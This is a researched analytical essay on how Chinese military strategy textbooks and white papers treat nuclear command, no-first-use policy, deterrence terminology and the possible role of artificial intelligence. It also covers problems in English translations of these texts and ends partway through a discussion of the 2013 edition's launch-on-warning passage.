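# Nuclear Forces and Artificial Intelligence in Authoritative Chinese Military Texts

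## China's nuclear forces, its military institutions and the meaning of intelligentization

*The Science of Military Strategy* (*Zhanlüe xue*) is a series of books by researchers and officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, on how a country should prepare for war and conduct it at the highest level. Two military institutions have produced editions since 1987. China publishes little about its nuclear plans, so foreign governments and scholars use these books, along with campaign manuals, white papers and military journals, to infer how the PLA thinks about nuclear weapons and, more recently, artificial intelligence.

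The question is whether these books propose that AI should have a part in commanding nuclear forces. That part could range from filtering radar data for an early-warning center to recommending a target or sending a launch order. Much of the Chinese vocabulary is too broad to distinguish these roles, so a few terms need explaining before the texts can serve as evidence.

### Who commands the nuclear forces

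The Central Military Commission, a Chinese Communist Party organ chaired by Xi Jinping, commands the PLA and its nuclear weapons. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, describes nuclear command as highly centralized, with units acting in strict compliance with the commission's orders. According to The Washington Times (2024), analysts at the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force think tank, concluded in a March 2024 study that Xi holds ultimate authority for a nuclear attack and that the PLA's regional commands are probably outside the chain that decides on one. The white paper's sentence on command names no level between the commission and the units, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the conclusion about regional commands.

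Three services hold China's nuclear weapons. The Pentagon estimates that the stockpile was in the low 600s of warheads in 2024. The Rocket Force, called the Second Artillery until the end of 2015, operates the land-based missiles, the Navy has missile submarines, and the Air Force has bombers. On July 6, 2026, one of the submarines fired what was probably a Julang-2 missile more than 7,200 kilometers into the Pacific, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026). It was the first test of that missile at its maximum range, although the Pentagon believes that China has already replaced its deployed Julang-2s with the longer-range Julang-3.

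The Rocket Force has both nuclear and conventional capabilities. A defense white paper quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, from when the force was called the Second Artillery, assigns it medium- and long-range precision strikes as well as nuclear retaliation. A passage about AI in the Rocket Force is therefore not necessarily about nuclear weapons, and readers have to check which missiles the writer means.

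"Nuclear command and control" means the people, procedures and communications through which leaders order nuclear weapons into use or hold them back. Every nuclear state wants such a system to prevent any weapon from being fired without an order (negative control) and to ensure that every weapon is fired when the order comes (positive control), but these aims are in tension. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* traces the Chinese system to regulations that the Central Military Commission issued in 1967. Chinese leaders put negative control first, even where it conflicted with the survivability of the missile force. Because China intended only to retaliate, it also needed a way to establish that a nuclear attack had taken place, and communications that could carry an order from the top leaders to missile launch battalions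 after that attack.

AI could in principle be used at either of those last two points without making the decision itself. A program might help to tell a real attack from a false alarm, or route an order around a destroyed relay station. The long-standing preference for strict control is some reason to expect caution about delegating anything more, but it is weak evidence because it dates from 1967, when nobody was considering this technology.

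### No first use and nuclear counterattack

Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has declared that it will never be the first to use nuclear weapons, a policy known as no first use. In its 2025 white paper, the government says this commitment holds "at any time and under any circumstances" and unconditionally promises not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none or against nuclear-weapon-free zones. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) describes the white paper as the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in some 20 years, but notes that it gives little explanation for China's current build-up.

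The military version of the pledge is much the same. The 2013 edition limits nuclear use to self-defense after an enemy country has used nuclear weapons against China (p. 172), according to the excerpts Gregory Kulacki translated for *The Chinese Military Updates Chinese Nuclear Strategy* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2015). The pledge leaves open how certain the leaders must be that an attack is under way and how long they must wait before responding, which are the matters that sensors and software affect most directly.

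The PLA calls this retaliation "nuclear counterattack". An article from the Jamestown Foundation reports that the 2013 edition describes it as the "sole form" in which China's nuclear force would be in actual combat. The edition also ties it to an older maxim, *houfa zhiren*, or "gaining mastery by striking only after the enemy has struck". The 2025 white paper includes "striking only after being attacked" as a principle of Chinese defense policy as a whole.

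Outsiders cannot verify such a promise, and they disagree about how far to trust it. But a nuclear counterattack is the only nuclear operation that PLA writers acknowledge planning for, so if their books describe any role for AI in Chinese nuclear command, it should appear in their discussions of how to command a counterattack.

### Why *weishe* is wider than "deterrence"

Since Thomas Schelling's work in the 1960s, English-language strategists have distinguished deterrence, the use of threats to keep an opponent from doing something, from compellence, the use of threats to make an opponent do something. The Chinese word *weishe*, usually translated as "deterrence", covers both. The PLA's 2011 volume of military terminology, quoted by the Heritage Foundation (2017), defines a *weishe* strategy as displaying or threatening armed power "in order to compel an opponent to submit".

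*Science of Military Strategy (2020 Ed.) Chapter 8* (2020), from the PLA's National Defense University, treats strategic *weishe* (*zhanlüe weishe*) as a form of military struggle. A state displays its strength and its resolve to use it so that the opponent expects to lose more than it could gain and concedes, compromises or yields. According to the chapter, *weishe* can stop an opponent from acting or coerce it into acting, and both functions come down to making the opponent submit. It requires strength, determination and the communication of both to the other side. It also requires the two sides to reason in roughly the same way, since an opponent willing to fight to the death at any cost will not be swayed by the prospect of losses.

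Rice (2025), in *Understanding Weishe*, finds the foundations of *weishe* not so different from those of classic deterrence theory, but prefers to leave the word untranslated because the right English equivalent changes with the situation. In peacetime, *weishe* may consist of exercises or a display of new weapons. In a crisis, it can extend to information attacks and to military strikes meant as a warning. It continues after war begins, and the University's text counts a "surgical" strike in a local war as a use of it.

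The University's text lists five types of strategic *weishe* as important for China: nuclear, conventional, space, information and people's war. The last is the threat of a whole population mobilized against an invader. One of the mentions of AI in the chapter on strategic *weishe* comes in the passage on people's war, which says that AI and information technology give that old idea "new vigor and vitality". Someone searching an English translation for "artificial intelligence" and "strategic deterrence" would find the two terms close together and could easily mistake the passage for one about nuclear weapons.

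The term *weishe* is broader than China's stated nuclear policy. The 2020 edition defines nuclear *weishe* in general terms as a threat that makes an opponent either obey or give up its plans, which leaves room for compulsion. The 2013 edition limits China's own nuclear *weishe* to preventing nuclear attack and nuclear threats, and rules out using it to deter non-nuclear military activity (p. 172). The two passages are compatible, since a textbook may define a concept more broadly than its own country applies it. The definition alone therefore does not show that China intends to coerce anyone with nuclear weapons.

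### Mechanization, informatization, intelligentization

Chinese military writers divide the PLA's modernization into three overlapping stages. Mechanization (*jixiehua*) introduces engines, armor, ships and aircraft. Informatization (*xinxihua*) adds networks, sensors and precision weapons. Intelligentization (*zhinenghua*) brings artificial intelligence into weapons, command and organization. In *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, Iida draws on the 2013 edition (pp. 91–92) to explain the reasoning behind the first two stages. In this account, war draws on materials, energy and information. Mechanized war relied on materials and energy to destroy people and things. In informatized war, the side with better information can coordinate its services more efficiently and paralyze the enemy's chain of command, for instance by a cyberattack.

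A missile unit shows what each stage changes:

- **Mechanization** gives the unit a vehicle. The DF-41, an intercontinental missile, travels on a mobile launcher of the kind pictured in Army Recognition's *China expands nuclear missile silos and triad forces to challenge US deterrence* (2025), so a crew can drive it away from a base whose position the enemy knows.
- **Informatization** connects the vehicle. Orders and target data reach the crew over a digital network, and headquarters can see where the launcher is and whether it is ready. The 2013 edition puts this kind of improvement at the center of nuclear force building, together with command and control, early warning and rapid response (p. 148).
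- **Intelligentization** adds software that learns from data. A program might predict from sensor readings which launcher will break down next, or a neural network might guide the missile in flight.

The last two examples are realistic. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, reports that the PLA is buying AI for predictive maintenance, among other purposes, and is reportedly developing neural networks to guide missiles. These findings cover the armed forces in general and do not place either technology in a nuclear unit. Neither technology is involved in deciding to launch. A missile brigade could use AI in its workshops, trucks and warheads while the Central Military Commission continued to make every nuclear decision without it. By itself, a call to "intelligentize" the Rocket Force is evidence only of an interest in AI.

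Chinese writers also disagree about where the third stage begins. Iida describes some officers who see intelligentized warfare as a break comparable to gunpowder or the steam engine, and others who see it as the highest form of informatized warfare. Bresnick considers the definitions of both terms purposefully vague. As of mid-2024, the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized war.

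The term "intelligentization" was in use by January 2016, when *PLA Daily*, the armed forces' newspaper, ran an article on an intelligentized military revolution. The leadership adopted it in October 2017, when Xi urged the PLA, in a speech to the 19th Party Congress, to speed up military intelligentization. The government's 2015 defense white paper described war as evolving only toward informatization, but the 2019 edition added that intelligentized warfare "is on the horizon". The 14th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2021, directed the military to develop mechanization, informatization and intelligentization together.

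The 2013 edition appeared in December 2013, nearly four years before Xi's speech. It described an informatized force because that was the official program at the time. If it left AI out of nuclear command, that omission does not show a decision against using AI there.

### The two institutions and their books

The Academy of Military Science does research for the high command. Its strategic research department wrote the 2013 edition. The National Defense University teaches, and its students are commanders at the level of senior colonel and above. (It has a namesake in Washington, a US government institution whose scholars are among the closest readers of the Chinese one's books.) One of those scholars, Joel Wuthnow, gives the publishing history in China Brief's *What I Learned From the PLA's Latest Strategy Textbook*:

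| Year | Institution | Notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | Academy of Military Science | |
| 1999 | National Defense University | |
| 2001 | Academy of Military Science | |
| 2013 | Academy of Military Science | "The 2013 edition"; appeared in December |
| 2015 | National Defense University | |
| 2017 | National Defense University | Revision of the 2015 book; appeared in May |
| 2020 | National Defense University | Further revision; "the 2020 edition"; appeared in August |

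Wuthnow describes the books as doctrinal teaching materials rather than doctrine itself, which affects how much authority they carry. Those who wrote them probably had access to classified documents, including the military strategic guidelines, which serve as China's actual military strategy and which the Central Military Commission has not made public in recent years. A team under Lieutenant General Xiao Tianliang, the University's deputy commandant, coordinated the 2020 edition, and one to three specialists wrote each chapter. The edition's postscript lists the need to adapt to a shift in warfare from informatization to intelligentization among the reasons for the revision (p. 452).

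Some differences between the 2013 and 2020 editions may reflect only the books' different origins, rather than a change in the PLA's thinking. The 2013 edition came from a research department at the Academy, while the 2020 edition is a University textbook for senior officers. Chinese contacts have also suggested to Wuthnow that the University may now handle the strategic level of war and the Academy the lower levels, in which case the 2013 edition could have no direct successor.

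The University's 2017 and 2020 versions make a cleaner comparison because they share an editor and most of their structure. The later one is only ten pages longer and adds one chapter, on joint logistics. The 2017 version, published five months before Xi's speech, already mentioned intelligentization. Wuthnow found in China Brief that the 2020 version expanded on those mentions and made intelligentization a requirement in most of the chapters on the individual services.

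## Which Chinese military texts carry authority

Besides the strategy textbooks, Chinese sources on nuclear forces range from orders of the Central Military Commission to remarks by retired officers on television. The same sentence about AI and missile launches would mean something different in each. A text is authoritative if an institution has commissioned, reviewed and issued it as its own. Many texts meet only part of that definition, so authority is a matter of degree.

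### A scale of authority

Five questions help to place a text:

1. Who issued it? The Central Military Commission can commit the armed forces. An officer who publishes under an individual name commits nobody else.
2. Did several people write and review it? Review tends to remove eccentric opinions, but it can also hide disagreements.
3. Who were the intended readers? Authors who instruct officers have different reasons for candor from those who address foreign governments.
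4. Does it bind anyone? Troops must follow a regulation, while students only have to learn a textbook.
5. Do other official texts repeat the point? A claim that recurs in a white paper, a textbook and a leader's speech is unlikely to be one drafter's idea.

The first four questions produce a rough ranking, from most to least authoritative:

| Kind of text | Who stands behind it | Main readers | Binding? |
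|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' decisions and military regulations | Party leadership, Central Military Commission | The armed forces | Yes |
| White papers | The government | Chinese public, foreign governments | As a public commitment |
| Strategy textbooks | The Academy or the University | Senior officers, defense establishment | No |
| Campaign manuals | Military academies and services | Officers who plan operations | No, but close to practice |
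| Unsigned newspaper editorials | The newspaper | Troops and public | No |
| Signed newspaper articles | The author, with the editors' consent | Troops and public | No |
| Journal articles | The author, with the editors' consent | Specialists | No |
| Individual books | The author | Specialists and public | No |
| Television commentary | The speaker | Public | No |

The fifth question applies to a single claim rather than a whole text. No first use passes easily, since the government's white papers and the 2013 edition affirm it. Intelligentization as a general program also passes easily, since Xi, the 2019 defense white paper and the 2020 edition all support it. That support does not extend to a more specific proposal, such as having software choose targets for a missile brigade, even if it appears in the same chapter.

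The most authoritative texts are also the hardest to obtain. In November 2020, the Central Military Commission issued a binding outline for joint operations, in which several services fight together, but it has not published the text. In China Brief the following year, Wuthnow wrote that the outline might lead the University to revise *Science of Campaigns*, a manual that foreign analysts often cite. (A campaign is a series of battles under one plan, a level between strategy and tactics.) The manual's last edition dated from 2006, so analysts of PLA operations were left with a text 14 years older than the outline.

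A textbook can give indirect evidence of such documents. The postscript to the 2020 edition lists new military strategic guidelines as one reason for the revision. Wuthnow infers that the Commission updated the guidelines sometime after the October 2017 Party Congress. Some chapters may paraphrase the guidelines, but a reader without access to the guidelines cannot tell which chapters do.

A white paper is a public commitment, and breaking it would harm China diplomatically. But its drafters also want to reassure foreign governments, which can make it less frank than a book for officers. The PLA's public statements on hacking show how large the gap can be. In 2013, the official magazine *China Armed Forces* asserted that the Chinese military "has never supported any hacker attack", but the Academy's 2013 edition acknowledges that China has forces for attacking computer networks. According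 to Joe McReynolds's *China's Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* (China Brief, 2015), the edition describes specialized military units, teams in civilian agencies that act with the PLA's authorization, and outside groups that the state can mobilize.

The authority of a newspaper piece depends mostly on whether it is signed. An unsigned editorial in *PLA Daily* represents the view of the newspaper, which belongs to the Central Military Commission, while a signed article represents its author's view, although the editors chose to print it. A general on television may outrank both writers, but rank alone does not authorize him to speak for the PLA. McReynolds warns that PLA officers who theorize "loosely and grandiosely" about information warfare often speak only for themselves.

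A text low on the scale can still be the best evidence for some questions. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, considers high-level plans poor indicators of how AI is developing in practice, and notes that critics may dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk". Its study therefore examined 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defense-industry engineers and academics. Such people may know what a program can do long before it appears in a white paper, but they cannot establish whether the Commission wants to use it.

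Reading many authors together also helps show how common an opinion is. *PRC Writings on Strategic Deterrence* (Kaufman and Waidelich, 2023) covers about four dozen Chinese-language publications by military and civilian authors, mostly from 2017 to 2022. None called for China to match the United States in overall nuclear capability, but the writers disagreed about how large the arsenal should be. There was also a small, persistent debate over whether no first use would always be enough to deter an attack. An article questioning the pledge might look like a change of policy when read alone, but among these publications it is a minority view. Kaufman and Waidelich selected publications they judged to reflect the spectrum of debate, so their survey is a better guide to which positions exist than to how many people hold them.

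An official text on intelligentization may also be reliable about the PLA's goals but contain little about its current capabilities or practice. RAND, a US research organization, describes Chinese strategists as developing theory for a "world-class military" by 2050. It judges that achieving this will largely depend on applying big data and AI to military purposes.

### How much weight the strategy books can bear

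The strategy textbooks are the longest official works on the subject that outsiders can read, and specialists disagree about their status. The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In Their Own Words*, a series of translations for the US Air Force, introduces the 2020 edition as "a capstone document" on China's current military strategy. In American military usage, a capstone publication is the highest-ranking one in a body of doctrine, and the others must be consistent with it.

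Marcus Clay and Roderick Lee take a more modest view in *Unmasking the Devil in the Chinese Details* (2022), a study note for the same institute. They argue that the 2020 edition is neither a war plan nor a "bible", although censors did endorse it. That endorsement shows that the contents were acceptable for an official textbook, but not that the Central Military Commission had adopted every proposal in the book.

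The argument for giving the books considerable weight is based on how the institutions produce them. In China Brief, McReynolds describes the 2013 edition as a "heavily vetted consensus document", written by dozens of high-level authors. The University's 2020 edition was also a collective work, though on a smaller scale. An officer would have difficulty getting a private theory about AI into either edition unless colleagues found it at least respectable.

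But an institution's consensus can reflect its interests. The 2013 edition says that civilian hacking teams act under PLA authorization, a claim McReynolds suggests may have been an attempt to "plant the flag" in a power struggle with civilian ministries. Passages on nuclear forces deserve the same suspicion. When military authors call for better early warning or a more advanced command network, they may be describing an agreed program or asking for one.

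The textbook interpretation fits the evidence better than the capstone one. Two institutions publish overlapping series under the same title, which would be strange if either book governed the rest of Chinese doctrine. *Chinese Military Strategy* (Kulacki 2017) also reports a conversation in which some of the 2013 edition's writers described their role narrowly. They said that the Academy neither assesses China's technical capabilities nor announces its military policies or its leaders' intentions. They described their book as an institutional assessment of China's strategic situation for the defense establishment and the political leadership to consider.

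A proposal in one of these books to use AI in nuclear command would therefore be important evidence, because it would show that a leading military institution considered the idea fit to teach to senior officers or put before the leadership. Showing that China had adopted the idea would require a decision from higher up or evidence from the forces.

### The intended readers

If the strategy books are partly messages to foreigners, they may exaggerate China's strength or hide its plans. The 2013 authors told Kulacki that they had not considered how their writing would affect readers abroad. They knew foreigners might read the book but were writing for Chinese colleagues and leaders.

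One word in the 2013 edition gives this account some support. The edition says that China "can" launch its nuclear missiles on warning of an attack, before the incoming warheads explode. Foreign readers could take this as a claim about technology or an announcement of policy. The authors told Kulacki they meant only that such a launch would, in their view, be compatible with no first use. They had not explained this because their Chinese readers would already know the context. Authors writing a threat for Washington would probably have chosen the word more carefully. Still, the testimony is not decisive, since people who had written with foreigners in mind might also deny it to a foreign visitor.

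Clay and Lee suspect that the series is also meant for foreign readers, and its publishing history gives them some grounds. *The science of military strategy* (Peng and Yao, 2005) is an English translation of the Academy's 2001 edition, with 25 pages of selected Chinese and English terms at the back. The PLA's own Military Science Publishing House issued it in Beijing, so someone in the Chinese military clearly wanted foreigners to read that edition. But the translation came four years after the original, and it is weak evidence of which readers the Academy had in mind for its 2013 edition or the University for its 2020 textbook.

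The two positions are closer than they seem. Authors can write for Chinese officers while knowing that foreign analysts will buy the book, and institutions can review the text with both groups in mind. The foreign readership probably affects what the authors leave out more than what they include. A book on open sale is a poor place for the details of nuclear command, whoever its main readers are. If such a book contains nothing about AI in launch decisions, the authors may have had nothing to report, or they may have withheld what they knew.

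### When different people say different things

The 2013 edition also contains a remark that makes individual commentary harder to interpret. It states that speaking with one voice, from the highest levels to the lowest, can often strengthen deterrence, but that the results might sometimes be even better "when different things are said by different people", according to a translation by Michael Chase quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *China's Science of Military Strategy (2013)*.

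The reasoning is presumably that mixed messages leave an opponent unsure of what China would do. Suppose the government repeats that it will never use nuclear weapons first, while a general suggests on television that an attack on a major dam would be an exception. A foreign government may believe the official statement and still hesitate to attack a dam. Similarly, if a retired officer hinted that computers would launch China's missiles after the leadership's death, the hint might deter an attack even if no such system existed.

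It is therefore a mistake either to ignore all individual commentary or to treat it as leaked policy. The general might be expressing a personal opinion, with or without the tolerance of superiors, or might be following instructions. The remark in the 2013 edition is a reason not to rule out instructions, but it does not identify any particular statement as a planned signal. The edition also describes mixed messages as an occasional advantage rather than the normal practice.

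A sensible rule is to attribute a statement to its author until an official text repeats it, as sometimes happens. McReynolds found that the 2013 edition of the Academy's book included the view that a country can attack foreign civilian infrastructure through computer networks with less risk of escalation than by conventional means. Some of the PLA's more hawkish theorists had long promoted a similar idea, and its appearance in the book suggested to McReynolds that they might be gaining influence. Although their earlier articles were poor evidence of the PLA's position at the time, they turned out to be useful for judging how it might change.

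### Comparing editions

The 2013 and 2020 editions come from different institutions, so a reader who wants to follow change over time has to compare the Academy's 2001 edition with its 2013 edition, and the University's 2017 edition with its 2020 edition.

Early warning, the detection of an incoming attack, shows why. The Academy's 2013 edition includes it among the priorities for nuclear force building (p. 148). The University's 2020 edition has a section on strategic reconnaissance and early warning, which it calls a "cornerstone of national security" (pp. 217–219). Someone with only these two books might conclude that the PLA's interest had grown gradually over seven years.

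The chapter on war operations in the University's 2017 version covered eight types of operation, but not strategic reconnaissance and early warning. Wuthnow writes in China Brief that the section on it was one of two added to that chapter in 2020. The University therefore began to teach it as a separate type of operation between May 2017 and August 2020. It is unknown whether the Academy's view changed during those years.

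Comparing the 2013 and 2020 texts makes the change in their treatment of AI look more abrupt than it was, because the University's 2017 version already mentioned intelligentization and the 2020 version built on it. In the chapter on the navy, for example, the 2017 section on equipment concentrated on mechanized and informatized systems, while the 2020 version also called for progress on "intelligentized equipment" (p. 367). Comparing the University's two versions also reveals deletions that can't be found by reading the 2020 text alone.

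Even comparing editions within one series requires some caution. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Chase found that the Academy's 2013 edition covered nuclear policy in much more detail than its predecessor. But the two editions had different purposes. A Chinese general who had worked on both told Kulacki that the earlier one responded to the new technologies of the 1991 Gulf War, while the 2013 edition had no equally specific origin and was more "forward-looking". Some of the additional nuclear material may therefore reflect a broader assignment rather than a new policy.

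As of December 2026, the August 2020 revision appears to be the latest edition from either institution. Outsiders might not learn of a new one immediately, since Western analysts began obtaining the 2013 edition only in the summer of 2014, about half a year after it appeared. The 2020 edition predates the wide use of large language models, so it cannot contain the University's considered view of them.

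### Errors in translation

Many foreign readers know the 2020 edition only in English. The China Aerospace Studies Institute produced its version with an automated translation engine and warns readers to expect inconsistencies and errors. Some of these affect the terms that matter most for AI and nuclear weapons:

| English in the translation | Chinese term | Correct meaning | Likely source of the error |
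|---|---|---|---|
| "military intelligence" | *zhinenghua* (智能化) | intelligentization | English uses "intelligence" both for mental ability and for information about an enemy; Chinese has separate words |
| "accusations" | *zhikong* (指控) | command and control | The word normally means "to accuse", but military writers use it as an abbreviation |
| "nuclear and permanent" | *hechang* (核常) | nuclear and conventional | *Chang* is short for "conventional" but can also mean "constant" |

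A search of this translation for "command and control" would miss the passages where the term appears as "accusations". A reader looking for AI might skip a paragraph on "military intelligence", thinking it was about spying. The third error removes the clue that a passage about the Rocket Force covers both kinds of missile.

Other translations have different problems. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, has published the PLA National Defense University's chapter on strategic deterrence in Chinese and English side by side. The English definition of strategic deterrence says "the country and the army are forced to concede, compromise or yield", but in the Chinese, the country and its army force the opponent to yield.

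The passage on levels of nuclear deterrence contains a subtler mistake. The English describes "maximum" deterrence as relying on "the armed threat of the first large-scale nuclear strike". The Chinese refers to a threat to disarm the opponent with such a strike, which requires a force able to destroy most of the opponent's weapons before they can be fired. The English also omits the name of the next level, "minimum nuclear deterrence", which relies on a small number of weapons aimed at cities. A reader searching the English for that term would therefore miss the PLA's definition in this passage.

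"Military intelligence" also appears in this translation, in a sentence about types of deterrence "related to national and military intelligence". The Chinese is *guoqing junqing* (国情军情), which means a country's national and military conditions, not AI. Readers relying on the English could therefore miss a reference to AI in the other translation and wrongly see one here. The Chinese text on the page contains scanning errors, so it needs checking against the printed book. In the chapter's title, for example, the second character of "strategic" has become the character for "bribe".

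## The 2013 edition on nuclear deterrence and counterattack

The Academy of Military Science's 2013 edition discusses nuclear weapons mainly on pages 170 to 178, which cover deterrence, nuclear war and arms control, and pages 228 to 235, which cover the Second Artillery, as the Rocket Force was then called. The China Aerospace Studies Institute published the full English translation as *PLA's Science of Military Strategy (2013)*. The institute notes that the PLA had made the book a priority research topic for 2011, and presents the result as China's "codified" strategy, a stronger claim than the book's writers have made for it.

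Two papers give close readings of the nuclear pages. *The Chinese Military Updates China's Nuclear Strategy* (Kulacki, 2015) examines what the book means for American policy. Michael Chase, an American analyst of the Chinese military, compares the book with earlier editions in a two-part article, *Nuclear Policy Issues in the 2013 Edition of The Science of Military Strategy* (China Brief, 2015). Kulacki and Chase sometimes translate the same sentence differently, but the Union of Concerned Scientists printed the Chinese text beside Kulacki's excerpts, so readers can resolve some of the differences.

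### What the weapons are for

The 2013 edition says that China's nuclear deterrent is directed only at nuclear-armed states, and only at their nuclear attacks and threats (p. 172). It adds that the deterrent's effect in non-nuclear matters is "not evident", so the passage is a judgment about usefulness as well as a statement of policy.

According to the same passage, these limits make the purpose of the deterrent "progressively more focused". Kulacki asks what broader purpose it might have had before. He points to an older Second Artillery manual that discussed putting nuclear forces on alert in response to conventional attacks on large dams or nuclear power plants. He suggests that the 2013 edition may have dropped that idea. But the Chinese word he translates as "progressively", *jin yibu*, means "further". The sentence may mean only that the second limit narrows the purpose more than the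 first did.

The pages on the Second Artillery give nuclear weapons a larger role. According to the second part of Chase's article, they assign nuclear deterrence a primary part in containing large-scale war and restraining China's main opponents (pp. 228–229). They also say that the missile force helps protect a "period of strategic opportunity" in which China can concentrate on economic development (p. 231), and that nuclear weapons mark the country's standing as a major power (pp. 230–231).

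This is difficult to reconcile with p. 172, since a large-scale war could be entirely conventional. One possible explanation is that China's nuclear weapons deter such a war by existing, whatever China threatens to do with them. Kulacki quotes the writers on the "latent influence" that nuclear weapons have on an enemy's military activity. An opponent might avoid a big conventional war with any nuclear state for fear that it would turn nuclear, even if that state had promised never to escalate. A less charitable explanation is that the missile force's own chapter is likely to give a generous estimate of the force's importance.

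The 2013 edition calls an effective counterattack the foundation of effective deterrence (p. 235). It varies on how much damage the counterattack must do. On p. 172 the damage has to be unbearable for the enemy, while on pp. 231–232 "a certain degree" is enough. It also recommends keeping opponents uncertain about China's nuclear strength and about the scale and timing of a counterattack (p. 173). This helps a small force because an attacker has to allow for it being larger or quicker than it looks.

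### How a counterattack would work

The 2013 edition distinguishes two ways of using nuclear weapons in "actual combat" (*shizhan*), the preemptive strike and the retaliatory strike, and allows China only the second. It calls the nuclear counterattack the "sole form" of nuclear use in this context. Chase cites p. 235 for the statement that deterrence is the principal way of employing nuclear forces, but gives no separate page for "sole form". He warns against translating *shizhan* as "nuclear warfighting", a term American strategists use for attempts to destroy an enemy's nuclear forces and limit the damage to one's own side. The rest of the edition's section does not describe such attempts.

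The 2013 edition describes nuclear war, especially on a large scale, as less likely than during the Cold War but still possible, because most nuclear powers have refused to rule out first use and a conventional war could escalate (p. 171). It says the top leadership would decide on any counterattack, and command would be centralized. Nuclear forces would first have to survive behind "tight defenses", then strike a few key points whose loss would affect the whole strategic situation (pp. 175–176). The Second Artillery and the Navy would need a single plan to coordinate targets and timing and make the best use of the surviving weapons (p. 175).

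Kulacki concludes that China would target cities. The passage he relies on (p. 175) compares attacks on military targets and on cities without choosing between them. Attacking military targets is easier to defend politically and can give a side the initiative, but it takes many accurate and powerful weapons. Destroying an opponent's nuclear forces usually also requires striking first, which the 2013 edition associates with strong nuclear powers that have offensive strategies. Attacking cities takes fewer and less advanced weapons, and the timing of the strike matters less. For a country with a small arsenal and a pledge not to strike first, the comparison clearly favors cities, although the "key points" mentioned on the next page could include other targets.

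Cities do not move, so a counterattack on one would do much the same damage a day later as it would within minutes. China would therefore need to launch quickly only if its own missiles were in danger.

The counterattack should be terrible but restrained. It must cause damage the enemy cannot bear, while Chinese commanders control its intensity, pace and range of targets (p. 176). The aim is to avoid a continuing nuclear exchange, not to win a nuclear war. Kulacki translates what is to be avoided as "the situation of a nuclear counterattack", which makes no sense in a passage about carrying one out. The Chinese term, *he duigong*, means that both sides attack each other with nuclear weapons.

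Kulacki adds that China would hold back some of its surviving weapons for further retaliation, and that its strategists expect the enemy to recognize the limited strike as an attempt to stop the war. A government that has just lost a city may not see it that way. This part of the book does at least address what happens after the first salvo. Chase notes that the previous edition offered no such guidance on controlling escalation.

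### What threatens the force, and what the writers ask for

All of this assumes that enough missiles survive to be fired and that enough warheads get through. The writers doubt both. They call China's nuclear security situation increasingly complex and give four reasons, which Chase summarizes:

1. The United States, China's main potential adversary, is building a missile defense system in East Asia.
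2. China has more nuclear-armed neighbors to consider. India's arsenal has grown rapidly, and the writers see little chance of an early solution on the Korean Peninsula.
3. The United States is developing "prompt global strike", a plan for hitting distant targets quickly with conventional weapons. It could use them against China's nuclear missiles.
4. As the United States and Russia reduce their arsenals, other countries will press China to accept limits on its own.

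The first and third are more dangerous in combination. *China's Nuclear Forces Feeling U.S. Pressure* (Kulacki 2015) explains that Chinese strategists fear the two together could permit a disabling first strike. To use invented figures, if China had 50 missiles able to reach the United States and a surprise attack destroyed 45, a defense that could never stop 50 might stop most of the remaining five. A defense too weak to matter against Russia could therefore still worry China. The 2013 edition says that missile defense increasingly affects the "reliability and effectiveness" of a Chinese counterattack, and that conventional strikes on the missile force would put China in a passive position (p. 171).

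A third danger is an attack on command networks, although the evidence for this is less direct. Kulacki reports that the PLA is particularly concerned about the integrity of its command and control systems. Its strategists believe that space and cyber weapons can disable the information systems leaders need to make decisions, and that modern war forces those leaders to decide quickly. None of the 21 excerpts he translated describes an attack on nuclear command. The closest is a remark that the United States is putting great effort into space and cyber forces (p. 52).

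The 2013 edition lists its remedies in one long sentence on p. 148, with the stated aim of making the deterrent more credible. It calls for informatization, command and control, early warning and rapid response, as well as mobile missiles that can penetrate defenses and survive an attack. Rapid response appears twice in the Chinese sentence, once alongside command and early warning and once among the qualities of the force itself.

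The chapter on the Second Artillery is more specific about weapons. It says the force must survive to counterattack and must get through missile defenses to do enough damage. It therefore gives priority to launchers that can move and fire quickly, missiles carrying several warheads, and hypersonic glide vehicles, which maneuver on the way to their targets (pp. 233–234). It also calls for a larger share of intercontinental missiles, because China's main opponent is an ocean away. Chase found a similar call for new missile submarines.

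The 2013 edition's discussion of arms control supports the same program. It favors disarmament in principle, but describes China's nuclear strength as "still comparatively weak" and advises China to develop its forces first so that it can later negotiate from a better position (p. 178).

The book is much less specific about command and early warning than about missiles. It names both as priorities but, as Kulacki observes, does not explain how the PLA would confirm that an attack was coming. This omission matters on p. 175, where the book considers launching before the enemy's warheads arrive.

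### The launch-on-warning passage

The passage is only two sentences long in Chinese and does not use the term "launch on warning". It begins with two requirements, that conditions be in place and that the launch be necessary, without explaining either. The conditions presumably include a working warning system and missiles that crews can fire within minutes. The word "necessary" suggests that launching early would be an exception. An attack by a few missiles that left most of the Chinese force intact might not make an early launch necessary.

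The verb *ke* comes next. Like the English "can," it may express either ability or permission, and much of the later disagreement is about this word.

The passage also requires the Chinese side to have established that the enemy has already launched, that the missiles are nuclear, and that they are aimed at China. Kulacki translates *queshi panming* as "confirming" the launch, but the Chinese is more emphatic, and Chase's "clearly determined" is closer. The passage does not specify who has to be certain, which sensors would supply the evidence, or whether two independent systems would have to agree.

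The second of the three facts is the hardest to establish, because satellites and radar can detect a missile and predict where it will land but cannot determine whether its warhead is nuclear. Four pages earlier, the 2013 edition warns of American conventional weapons aimed at China's nuclear missiles. A conventional attack would not justify a nuclear response under the rules on p. 172, but a warning center might be unable to tell a conventional missile flying toward a Chinese missile base from a nuclear one. The launch-on-warning passage contains no instructions for that case.

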